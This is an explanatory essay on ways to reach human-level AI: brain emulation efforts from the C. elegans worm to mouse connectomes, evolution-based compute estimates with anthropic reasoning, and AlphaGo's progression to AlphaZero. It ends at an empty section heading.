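Whole brain emulation is the strictest way to copy a brain. A builder who copied every cell and connection would not need to know which skills people inherit and which they learn, because the copy would contain both. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gives a roadmap for doing this. It distinguishes a simulation, which produces the same outputs as a brain, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal steps.

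*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions. But if you asked it about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either have the memory or tell you it didn't.

### From brain tissue to a running model

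Researchers first record as much of the living animal's brain activity as they can, because recordings are the only direct evidence of how its brain cells behave. They then kill the animal and preserve its brain with chemicals. A machine cuts the tissue into slices tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and an electron microscope photographs each slice. The pictures must be sharp enough to show the thinnest nerve fibres, which are only about 50 nanometres across.

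Next, software traces each neuron from slice to slice. A fibre one millimetre long can run through 50,000 pictures, and a mistake in any of them may cut the neuron in two or join it to a neighbour. People then check and correct the tracing, which is called proofreading. The result is a connectome, a map of all the neurons and the synapses between them.

A connectome shows which cells connect but shows little about what the connections do. Modellers still have to work out how strong each synapse is, whether it excites or inhibits the next cell, and how each cell turns its inputs into signals. They fit these values to the recordings, or estimate them from visible features such as the size of a synapse. Then they run the equations for all the cells together. Finally, they connect the model to a body, usually a virtual one, because without a body it has no behaviour to compare with the animal's.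 Simulated senses send signals to the model, which moves simulated muscles.

### How much detail is enough?

Sandberg and Bostrom didn't know how finely a model would have to reproduce a brain, so they estimated the computation needed at several levels of detail. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* gives their figures for three levels of a human brain:

| Level of detail | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Forecast year for a supercomputer |
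|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | Which neurons fire, and when | 10^18 | 2019 |
| Electrophysiology | Electrical currents within each neuron | 10^22 | 2033 |
| Metabolome | Chemical concentrations as well | 10^25 | 2044 |

Even the first level needs a thousand times as much computing power as Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate (10^15 FLOP/s) for matching what a brain can do by any method.

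El Capitan, an American supercomputer, reaches about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s. That is enough for the first level but about 6,000 times too slow for the second. Zanichelli and colleagues also estimated the computing power needed for a compromise that divides each neuron into five electrical compartments. They think simulating a human brain this way would need a cluster on the scale of Colossus, which the company xAI built from 100,000 graphics chips. Memory and the links between chips may limit simulations more than arithmetic speed does. El Capitan does about 42,000 times more arithmetic per second than a leading supercomputer of 2004, but has only about 540 times more memory.

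So hardware rules out only the finest levels of detail. Nobody knows which level is enough, and the most direct way to find out is to build a complete emulation of a small animal and compare it with the real animal.

### The worm that is still hard to emulate

The obvious animal to start with is the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues published its connectome in 1986, after about 15 years of work. Their computer had 64 kilobytes of memory, which was too little for the task, so they traced the neurons with coloured pens on printed photographs.

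Almost 40 years later, still no model did everything the worm does. OpenWorm, an open project that began in 2011, produced a simulated worm that crawls, but its neurons received no feedback from the senses. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm added this feedback. It has 96 muscles and 136 neurons, fewer than half of the neurons in a real worm, and it wriggles through simulated fluid in a realistic zigzag as it follows a chemical. Real worms also learn which smells go with food, search differently when food disappears, and sleep.

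Wiring alone was not enough, partly because signals in the worm don't travel only along the wires. In a 2023 experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers activated neurons with light and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often went where the wiring map did not predict. Neurons also release neuropeptides, molecules that can drift to cells the neurons don't touch. The worm has more than 300 kinds of neuropeptide, and no simulation of the worm included them.

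Another reason is that the cells' properties are mostly unknown. BAAIWorm's model neurons could be checked against direct electrical recordings for only five representative cells. The synapses were tuned until the whole network's activity looked right. But very different settings can produce the same activity, so a good match doesn't show that the settings are correct.

Worms also differ from each other more than people expected. Up to half of the synaptic connections can vary between two worms of the same age and sex, and the 1986 map combined several animals. A modeller who takes the wiring from one worm and the neural activity from another is combining data that may not match. No one has recorded all of a worm's neurons at once, partly because the worm keeps bending, and the best recordings cover about half of them.

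Some researchers have tried to do without the wiring. One team trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the neurons would do next. The predictions were good for about 20 steps, or roughly 14 seconds. Based on how much the predictions improved with more data, the team estimated that predicting 180 steps, about two minutes, would require recordings from some 8,400 worms. This is the compute route on a very small scale, using data instead of knowledge about the worm's structure.

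The worm is good evidence that a connectome isn't enough, but weaker evidence that emulating a human is hopeless, as sceptics often use it to argue. For most of those 40 years researchers lacked the tools to activate single neurons and record many others, and few people were trying. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. The worm may also be an awkward case, because most of its neurons send graded signals instead of spikes and it relies heavily on neuropeptides.

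### What the fly's wiring predicted

In 2024, a large collaboration called FlyWire published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Proofreading it took 33 person-years, or about 19 minutes per neuron. An early attempt to trace neurons in the same brain had taken about 11 hours per neuron.

Philip Shiu, who also co-wrote the 2025 report, led a team that turned the map into a simple working model. Every neuron followed the same rule. It added up its inputs, slowly leaked charge, and fired on reaching a threshold. The strength of a connection depended on its number of synapses, and software had already predicted from the synapses' appearance which ones excite and which inhibit. The only number left to fit was the effect of one synapse. The team set it so that strong activity in the fly's sugar-sensing neurons would drive a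 particular motor neuron, which helps extend the feeding tube, to about 80% of its maximum firing rate.

The team then switched simulated neurons on and off and compared the results with experiments on real flies. Of 164 predictions about feeding and grooming, 91% were correct. The model also showed that a little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding.

This is much better than the worm's history would suggest, but the tests were fairly easy. They covered two well-studied circuits with short paths from the senses to the muscles, and mostly checked whether the model could identify which neurons matter for a response, not whether it could predict what a fly will do over the next minute. The model's neurons are silent until stimulated, whereas a real brain is always active. The model also leaves out slow chemical signals and learning. The results are good evidence that wiring carries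 a lot of information about simple reactions, but they reveal little about the rest of a fly's behaviour.

Another model from 2024 suggests how to fill in missing properties of cells. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues took the wiring of the fly's visual system, extended it to about 45,000 neurons, left the properties of each cell type open, and trained the network to detect motion in film clips. The simulated cells developed some of the same preferences that biologists had found in real flies, such as responding to movement in one direction. This worked well only when the model had the right wiring and the right synapses were excitatory or inhibitory. Knowing both a circuit's wiring and what it does may make up for some missing recordings. It is harder to see how this would work for a part of the brain whose function nobody can state so clearly.

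Researchers have mostly modelled the fly's body separately from its brain. In 2025 Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues built a virtual fly with 67 body segments that walks, flies and makes sharp turns like a real one. An ordinary artificial network controls it, and learned to do so by trial and error and by imitating recorded flies. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms it is a simulation, since nothing in it works like a fly's brain. A different virtual fly, NeuroMechFly, did use Lappalainen's visual model to follow another fly. Connecting brain and body more completely became easier in 2025, when researchers released a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, with about 166,000 neurons. The map includes the nerve cord, which controls the legs and wings, so modellers can follow a signal from the eye to the leg in one animal.

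### Why the mouse needs a different approach

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as a fly. The largest detailed map of its brain so far, which the MICrONS consortium published in 2025, covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, or about 0.2% of the brain. That volume contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Before cutting up the tissue, the team had recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the same mouse, so researchers can compare a cell's structure with its activity. By January 2025, people had proofread the long output fibres of only about 1,700 neurons.

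In another 2025 study, Eric Wang and colleagues predicted mouse brain activity without a wiring map. They trained a network on 900 minutes of recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching films, and it predicted how the neurons would respond to new films. Training a shared core on eight mice also gave better predictions than training a separate network for each mouse. Like the virtual fly, this model imitates the brain's outputs without copying its mechanism, and it covers only vision.

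The plan to record all of a brain's activity for a full emulation fails in the mouse. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can pick out single cells only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimetres. The largest recordings cover about a million neurons twice a second, which is too slow to catch individual spikes. In their 2025 report, Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that modellers will have to infer what most cells do from their structure and molecules. There is some evidence that this is possible, since a 2021 study of mouse cortex found that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength. Zanichelli's team wants to work out many more such rules in worms, flies and young zebrafish, where researchers can check them, and then apply them to larger brains.

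### Scaling up to 86 billion neurons

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated the cost of a complete mouse connectome. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* gives the figures as $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for human proofreading. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain and 1,200 times as many neurons. At the same prices, imaging a human brain would cost about $500–700 billion and proofreading it $9–26 trillion. The upper proofreading figure is close to a year's output of the American economy.

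Nobody will pay this, so a human connectome depends on automating the proofreading. In 2025 an AI system called PATHFINDER sped up proofreading 84-fold on high-quality images. If it did as well on an entire human brain, proofreading would cost about $100–300 billion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) gives a more optimistic estimate of $100 billion for the whole human connectome. It shows the cost per neuron falling from about $16,000 for the worm in 1986 towards $1 by 2030. But recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron, so costs would have to fall another hundredfold in about five years, and mammals' neurons are larger and harder to trace.

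At current speeds, imaging a human brain within ten years would also take about 30,000 electron microscopes. The raw images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, at least an eighth of all the digital storage in the world in 2025. Compression could reduce this by a factor of about 100, making it small enough for large data centres to store. The largest piece of human brain imaged in this detail so far is one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. The first release of that data contained about 16,000 cells, of which people had proofread 104.

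It is already possible to run a model with as many neurons as a human brain. A Chinese team simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on about 14,000 graphics processors, though the simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. Without a human connectome, the team used brain scans to estimate how many connections run between small regions, then filled in the individual connections at random. Such a model can reproduce some of the activity seen in a brain scanner, but it lacks the detailed wiring that presumably holds a person's knowledge and skills. This shows why *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* names data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main obstacle.

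The same summary estimates that emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons would cost at most a few hundred million dollars and could happen within the decade. For a human brain, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a rough estimate of a few decades. Both forecasts come from people who work in the field and depend on funding it doesn't yet have. AI has already sped up neuron tracing and could bring both dates forward.

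### Copying the learning method instead

Much of the work of copying a brain goes into details that may not matter. A machine might need only the brain's main methods, just as an aeroplane needs wings but not feathers. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues this in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence).

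Byrnes begins by agreeing that brains may be almost impossible to understand in detail. In 1996 the researcher Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to design a circuit of just 37 logic gates. The circuit worked partly through accidental physical effects, and it behaved differently on supposedly identical chips. Biological evolution had far more time to find such tricks. Neuroscientists have spent decades studying a group of about 30 neurons that produces the stomach rhythm in crabs and lobsters. They know its wiring but still can't fully explain how it works.

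However, those neurons just produce a rhythm, which Byrnes points out a programmer can do in one line of code. More generally, he thinks that if a brain circuit does something useful, people can find out what it does and why that helps, then write a program that does the same thing.

Byrnes is most confident about this for the neocortex, the large, fairly uniform sheet that makes up most of the human cortex. He sees it as a learning system that finds patterns, builds a model of the world, and uses the model to choose actions that bring rewards. A second, inherited part of the brain steers this system toward what matters, for example by drawing its attention to human speech. This part includes the brainstem and the hypothalamus, deep in the brain, where he thinks instincts originate.

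Byrnes expects the steering part to be much harder to understand. For example, an instinct might have helped our ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and harmed them in 499, so evolution would keep it, but there would be no neat explanation of what it is for. He thinks a builder could leave out most of these instincts, including the complicated social ones, and still get general intelligence, though understanding them would be very useful for giving the machine acceptable goals.

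This leads him to conclude that human intelligence is easier to understand than the nervous system of a microscopic worm. He means that someone building AI has a definite target, such as holding a conversation or inventing a technology, and can ignore everything else. Someone trying to explain the whole worm has to account for every quirk, including any that help it only once in five generations.

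The main objection is that nobody yet knows the neocortex's learning method. Byrnes admits that his optimism is a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling". He guessed that the method would lead to working AI within a few decades, but says that many neuroscientists expect it to take centuries to understand the brain. The stomach example also helps his case less than it seems to, because anyone can copy a rhythm by observing it. Many programs could try to "learn to predict the world and act on the predictions" and do it badly. The hard part is finding one that does it as well as a brain, from as little experience.

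Byrnes's argument requires only a simple learning method, and what that method learns can be as complicated as you like. Artificial neural networks are consistent with his general claim, because people wrote the short programs that trained them, even though nobody could write out many of the useful things they do as readable code. His argument depends on whether the cortex really uses one compact method, which the experiments on rewired ferrets did not settle. If evolution gave each area its own adjustments, a builder would have to find many methods.

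The two versions of copying would also progress very differently. Emulation needs enormous amounts of measurement but relatively little theory, since a good enough copy should work even if nobody understands why. Modellers still need to know which details matter and how to infer what they can't record. Progress is fairly easy to follow as emulations move from insect to mouse to human and the cost per neuron falls from $100 to $1, so a human emulation is unlikely to surprise anyone.

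Copying the brain's learning method requires little new measurement, but it does require a theory that doesn't exist yet. A small group with ordinary computers might find that theory next year, or it might take a century, and no one can use falling costs to estimate how close it is. A connectome could rule out theories that don't fit the wiring. Researchers can also program a candidate method and see how well it learns, although each test takes computation.

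## How much computation evolution used

A builder with no theory of how brains learn could still try random designs, keep the ones that work best, vary them and repeat. Natural selection produced human intelligence in roughly this way, using an enormous number of animals over hundreds of millions of years. It is the most extreme example of using computation in place of theory, so estimating the computation it used gives a rough upper limit on how much computation this approach could need.

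### From evolved minds to artificial ones

Birds, bats and insects showed that flight was possible long before people built aeroplanes. In 1976 Hans Moravec argued that evolved minds show the same about intelligent machines. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set this out as an argument with two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce human-level AI before long.

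It follows that people will produce it before long, meaning within centuries, unless a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention stops them. Chalmers supports the second premise by pointing out that engineers, unlike evolution, have foresight, so they should be able to do the same job much faster.

A critic could accept the first premise but reject the second by arguing that evolution needed supernatural help, a history too complicated to repeat, or an enormous amount of luck. Chalmers responds by adding to both premises that evolution produced human intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". This makes the second premise harder to deny, but it doesn't refute the critic. Anyone who thinks human intelligence took extraordinary luck now has to reject the first premise instead.

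Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two arguments from evolution. The first is that engineers could rerun evolution with genetic algorithms, which score a population of designs and copy the best ones with random changes. This requires computers fast enough to match the work that natural selection did. The second is that evolution's success shows the problem isn't extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it by some method. This requires no particular amount of computing, but it assumes that engineers can manage what evolution managed. Shulman and Bostrom note that this assumption needs separate support, and that somebody with enough confidence in engineers wouldn't need the evidence from evolution.

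### Counting every nervous system

The argument for rerunning evolution depends on how much computation evolution used. Ajeya Cotra (2020) estimated this in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* for Open Philanthropy, which also funded Carlsmith's study of the brain. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that would drastically change the world economy. Cotra used the estimate as the high end of a forecast of when such AI would arrive.

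The first animals with neurons lived about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. Cotra assumes that the typical ancestor since then was about as complex as a nematode, the kind of small worm that includes *C. elegans*. Between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes are alive today, so she takes 10^21 as the usual population. *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, and she allows each worm 10^4 FLOP/s. Multiplying the three figures gives

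10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP.

The estimate of the computation used to evolve human intelligence is based on nematodes because very small animals have probably been abundant throughout those 600 million years, whereas there have been billions of people for only a tiny part of that time. Seven billion human brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each do about 7 × 10^24 FLOP every second, almost as much as all the nematodes.

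In October 2026, *AI: AI Loops 101* (Parekh 2026) reported a New York Times estimate that OpenAI used nearly 10^27 calculations to train GPT-6 Astra. The research institute Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest training run it knows of. Cotra's estimate is about 100 trillion times the higher of these figures. By her figures, the world's nervous systems did as much computation every 100 seconds as GPT-6 Astra's whole training run.

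According to Epoch AI, the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate it would reach 10^41 FLOP in about 20 years, but companies have sustained this growth partly by spending more each year, which they can't do indefinitely. If spending stayed fixed, training compute would grow only as computing got cheaper. Shulman and Bostrom found that ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times more powerful, and at that rate reaching 10^41 FLOP would take about 94 years.

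Shulman and Bostrom had made their estimate by counting neurons. The world has about 10^19 insects, and they generously gave each one the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly. They then multiplied by ten to cover all other animals, for a total of 10^25 neurons. Simulating one neuron could take from about 1 to 10^10 FLOP/s, depending on the level of detail. They concluded that rerunning a billion years of evolution in one year would take 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, although their own factors put the low end nearer 10^34. With that correction, the year's total is between 3 × 10^41 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP. The low end works out to 10^25 FLOP for every second of evolution, the same as Cotra's figure. Their low-end total is about three times hers only because it covers a longer period.

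### How much of the search was wasted

Natural selection favours traits that leave more descendants, which are often traits other than intelligence. A better brain uses more energy and may take longer to mature. In a very dangerous environment, an animal may not live long enough to benefit from its ability to learn. Much selection also goes into contests such as the one between parasites and immune systems, which a builder of AI can ignore.

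Even when selection favours intelligence, it searches inefficiently. The same lethal mutations keep occurring. A population can also get stuck with a design that no small change improves, whereas an engineer would notice the problem and try something else. An engineer could also set a series of gradually harder intelligence tests and drop a poor candidate after a few of them, instead of simulating its whole life. Cotra adds that the size of a wild population depends on how many animals the environment can feed, so there were probably far more animals than an efficient search would need.

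It is very hard to estimate how much computation this would save. Shulman and Bostrom say it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Since current training runs are 14 orders of magnitude short of Cotra's figure, a saving of 5 would leave the project far out of reach, while a saving of 25 would have made it possible decades ago.

Existing AI gives some reason to expect that engineers will need much less computation than evolution did. Cotra's example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II. Its training took about 10^23 FLOP, which by her figures is less than evolution used in a second. If engineers were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which biologists think were tiny and resembled jellyfish. GPT-6 Astra, trained with less than two minutes' worth of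 evolution's computation, should have been hardly more capable. But the comparison makes language models look more efficient than they are, because they learn from text that people wrote, and it leaves out the computation evolution used to produce those people's intelligence.

### The cost of simulating a world

Cotra's sum covers only nervous systems. Real animals also had bodies and surroundings that tested them, which already existed in nature but which a programmer would have to simulate. If simulating each worm's surroundings took 10^4 FLOP/s, the same as simulating its neurons, the total would only double. But if the surroundings took 10^9 FLOP/s per worm, the total would rise to 10^46 FLOP, nearly all of it for simulating the surroundings.

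*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* takes this objection much further. Evolution changes DNA, and whether a piece of DNA spreads depends on the whole animal and its environment. The essay therefore argues that there is no reason to count the activity of neurons but leave out hearts, stomachs and the weather. It counts atoms instead, at one calculation per atom per second, and arrives at 10^70 calculations. The factors it lists multiply to 10^60, but either number would make rerunning evolution infeasible.

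| What the estimate counts | Number at any one time | FLOP/s for each | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm-sized nervous systems | 10^21 | 10^4 | 10^41 |
| Neurons | 10^25 | 1 to 10^10 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 |
| Atoms | 10^44 | 1 | 10^60 |

The atom count is a poor guide to how much computation a builder would need. A builder could leave out most of nature, just as Carlsmith could leave out most of a cell's chemistry. An artificial environment needs only enough detail to pick out the more intelligent candidates, and tracking every water molecule is unlikely to help. Shulman and Bostrom think that an environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than an accurate copy of nature, but nobody knows how simple it could be. Putting the candidates in robots would avoid the need to simulate an environment, but they would then have to evolve in real time, so the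 important stages might take millions of years.

Cotra kept 10^41 as her central figure because she saw reasons to move it in both directions. She expected engineers to search more efficiently than nature, but she also thought she might have missed something, such as the computation needed to simulate DNA in early animals with very few neurons. She put the chance at about 10% that training transformative AI with 2020 methods would take more computation than her evolutionary estimate allowed for, and said that 25% would also be defensible.

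### Only the winners ask

All these estimates assume that what worked once on Earth would work again. Evolution didn't produce human intelligence by pure guesswork. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived. If 10^40 creatures had each tried a random genome, the search could have found the right values for only about 133 bits, since 10^40 is about 2^133, whereas the human genome holds up to six billion bits. Natural selection got much further because it keeps partial successes, just as a searcher can solve a lock one switch at a time if it clicks whenever a switch is in the right position.

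But the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth may not be evidence of how likely that was. Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In one, small improvements lead all the way from the first nervous systems to human intelligence, and most planets with life end up with intelligent beings. In the other, workable designs are so rare that intelligent beings evolve on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. Even on that planet, they would find that evolution had produced them, just as we do. This is an observation selection effect, because everyone who can ask how intelligence evolved lives on a planet where it did.

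If the odds were that bad, 10^41 FLOP would no longer be an upper limit on the computation needed. One rerun of evolution would almost certainly fail, so a programmer would have to simulate a vast number of planets. The argument that the problem can't be very hard would also fail, because evolution would have solved the difficult part by luck.

### Two ways to reason about being an observer

Philosophers disagree about what we can learn from our own existence. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two leading views with a story. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if tails, each in a separate numbered room. Suppose one of them, Clara, finds that she is in room 7. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

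Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), Clara should reason as if she were a random member of some group of observers, in this case everyone God created. She was certain to be in one of the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had a 1 in 100 chance of being there if it landed tails. So heads is now 100 times as likely as tails, with a probability of 100/101.

Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), Clara's existence is also evidence that many people exist. Before she sees her room number, she should think tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Seeing the number cancels this out, and she ends up thinking heads and tails are equally likely.

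Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the worry that evolution got lucky almost disappears. If intelligence evolves easily, there should be something like 10^1000 times as many planets with people like us as there would be if it were extremely hard to evolve, so we should favour that possibility by the same factor. But if it were extremely easy, we would expect intelligence to have taken less than 4.5 billion years to appear on Earth, and we would expect to see alien civilisations. SIA may therefore favour moderate difficulty, but it still makes extreme difficulty wildly improbable.

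This conclusion hardly depends on biology. According to Shulman and Bostrom, someone who accepts SIA should bet ten billion dollars against one cent that intelligence isn't extremely hard to evolve, even if all the other evidence favoured extreme difficulty by a trillion trillion to one. SIA also implies that anyone who assigns any probability above zero to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. Many people will take these results as a reason to reject SIA.

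On SSA, if the group is evolved intelligent beings, the fact that we evolved favours neither possibility, because every member of the group evolved. Other facts about life on Earth can still be evidence, as long as intelligent observers weren't bound to find them.

### Crows and octopuses

The selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved among our own ancestors, not that clever animals evolved on other branches of the family tree. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses still evolved large nervous systems and good memories, and they use tools. Crows and their relatives split from our lineage about 300 million years ago, and elephants about 100 million years ago. Without training, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of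 food out of a tube.

Biologists call such cases convergent evolution. They are good evidence that going from a worm's nervous system to complex learning and tool use did not require extraordinary luck, since it happened several times on one planet.

Crows and octopuses may still have a kind of intelligence that can't develop much further, just as good chess programs didn't lead to general intelligence. All these animals also inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and Shulman and Bostrom say that nervous systems evolved only once. That ancestor may have had some less obvious advantage too. Eyes, for example, evolved separately in many lineages, but they all use light-sensitive proteins and some control genes already present in a common ancestor.

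No other animal has reached human-level intelligence. This is weaker evidence than it seems that such intelligence is hard to evolve, because the first species to reach it may prevent others from following. Humans are already the dominant tool-users, and our closest relatives, such as the Neanderthals, are extinct.

### What the timing reveals

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that the timing of human evolution suggests intelligence is rare. Intelligence took about 4 billion years to appear on Earth, which will be habitable for about 5.5 billion. Nothing we know of links the speed of evolution to the lifetime of a star, so the typical time needed for intelligence to evolve could be far shorter or far longer than the time available. If it were far shorter, we would expect to have appeared much earlier. Carter concluded that it is probably far longer, and that most planets like Earth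 never produce intelligence.

The same reasoning also limits how many lucky steps there could have been. Robin Hanson imagines someone who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The easiest takes 36 seconds on average and the hardest takes 100 hours. Most people who try this fail, and we hear only from those who succeed. In successful attempts, all the hard locks take about the same time to open, even if one of them would normally take a million years. The time left at the end is about as long as the time between hard locks. If there were many hard locks, a successful attempt would usually leave very little time.

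For evolution, a "hard step" is one that would normally take longer than the planet stays habitable. If intelligence requires n such steps in a fixed order, the chance of completing them by time t is proportional to t^n. Earth has about 1.1 billion habitable years left out of 5.5 billion. Among planets where intelligence evolves at all, the share where it appears at least this early is therefore

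(4.4 ÷ 5.5)^n = 0.8^n.

For seven hard steps, this chance is 21%, as Hanson calculated. For 20 steps it is about 1%, and for 100 it is about two in ten billion. Shulman and Bostrom put the limit at fewer than eight steps. That seems too strict, since a 21% chance is not unusual, but the timing is very strong evidence against hundreds of hard steps. However, the timing wouldn't reveal one kind of bad luck. On most planets, an early type of nervous system that can't develop into anything better might spread quickly and crowd out all rivals. This would make intelligence rare without changing when it appears on the planets that avoid the trap.

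The model limits the number of hard steps but not how improbable each one was, so a single step could account for the whole factor of 10^1000. The timing of the hard steps matters because builders who start with electronic computers don't have to repeat the origin of life or of complex cells. A hard step on the way from apes to humans would be more worrying, since neither crows nor octopuses have taken it. In Hanson's model, any hard steps before the last are spread evenly over Earth's history. Even if there were seven, there is a less than 1% chance that one of the first six fell within the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. The last step could still have fallen in that period, but Hanson's explanation of the split, modest improvements in imitation and speech, doesn't require a hard step.

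## Go and image recognition: built-in knowledge against computation

Researchers have built systems for the board game Go and for image recognition with more and with less built-in knowledge, and compared them directly. These comparisons are a modest test of how much computation such knowledge saves. We can't measure the savings from each piece of knowledge inherited through evolution, because nobody can rerun evolution.

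### How AlphaGo learned from people

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround more territory than their opponent. A chess player has about 35 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 80 turns, so there are roughly 35^80, or 10^123, ways to play. Go has about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, which gives roughly 10^360. Deep Blue's kind of search also needs a rule for judging who is ahead, and nobody had written a good one for Go.

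DeepMind's program AlphaGo learned to judge positions instead. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes three stages of training. First, a neural network learned from 160,000 games between strong human players to predict the next move, which it got right 57% of the time. A copy of this network then played earlier versions of itself, learning to win more often, until it beat the original in more than 80% of games. Finally, a second network learned to predict the winner by training on 30 million positions, each from a separate game of self-play.

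During a match, AlphaGo used both networks to guide a Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many sequences of moves and spends more time on those that have gone well so far. The first network suggested moves worth trying, and the second helped judge the resulting positions.

The builders also added some Go knowledge to the networks' input by hand, such as whether a "ladder", a forced chase that can cross the whole board, would succeed. With only the stones and recent moves as input, the first network's accuracy fell from 57% to 55.7%.

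AlphaGo was trained for about a month on 50 graphics processors. The match version ran on 176 graphics processors and 1,202 ordinary processors. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1.

### Learning without human games

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, learned without any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started with a network whose connections were random and showed it only the stones, the recent moves and whose turn it was. For each position, the network produces a probability p(a) for every move a, and a prediction v of the result. The program then searches 1,600 continuations and arrives at better probabilities, π(a), because looking ahead reveals mistakes the network would make on its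 own. It plays a whole game against itself in this way. The result, z, is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Apart from a small term that keeps the connections from growing too strong, training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a).

The first part shrinks as the network gets better at predicting the winner, and the second shrinks as its move probabilities get closer to those of the search. A better network then makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

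After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. It played on four of Google's TPU chips, which are designed for neural networks, while its opponent used 48.

That score exaggerates the benefit of doing without human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. Silver and colleagues found that two changes to the network's design each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it used the same design and learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games and kept the hand-made inputs. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. After a longer training run of 40 days, AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11.

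The researchers also trained the same kind of network to imitate human players. It was stronger than the self-taught program at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training.

The next program, AlphaZero, used even less knowledge of Go. The rules of Go stay the same if you rotate or reflect the board, and AlphaGo Zero had used this to turn each training position into eight. AlphaZero didn't, because its designers wanted one method that would also work for chess and its Japanese relative shogi, which lack this symmetry. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that AlphaZero won 61% of its games against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. It also beat the leading chess program, Stockfish, with 155 wins, 6 losses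 and 839 draws. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game-playing method can be both general and strong.

AlphaZero's win over AlphaGo Zero doesn't mean that knowing about symmetry was useless, since AlphaZero trained on far more games. It played 140 million games of Go in 13 days, with 5,000 TPUs generating them. (Yamashita (2019), in *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, noticed that the first version of the paper had given 21 million games and 34 hours.)

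A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000. That is a generous allowance for a professional's lifetime, and it makes the programs' experience easier to compare:

| Program | Human games studied | Games against itself | Self-play in human lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 160,000 | over 30 million | over 160 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | none | 4.9 million | 27 |
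| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | none | 29 million | 160 |
| AlphaZero | none | 140 million | 770 |

AlphaGo's self-play games took much less computation than the others, because it chose each move without searching ahead. The comparison with professionals is also a little unfair, because they learn from teachers and books that contain the lessons of millions of earlier games, and they could already see, plan and reason before their first game.

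People also search far less than programs do. In chess, AlphaZero examines about 60,000 positions a second, against 60 million for Stockfish, so what it has learned replaces much of the search. But a human grandmaster probably looks at only about 100 positions per decision, Demis Hassabis said, according to VentureBeat.

### What knowledge of Go is worth

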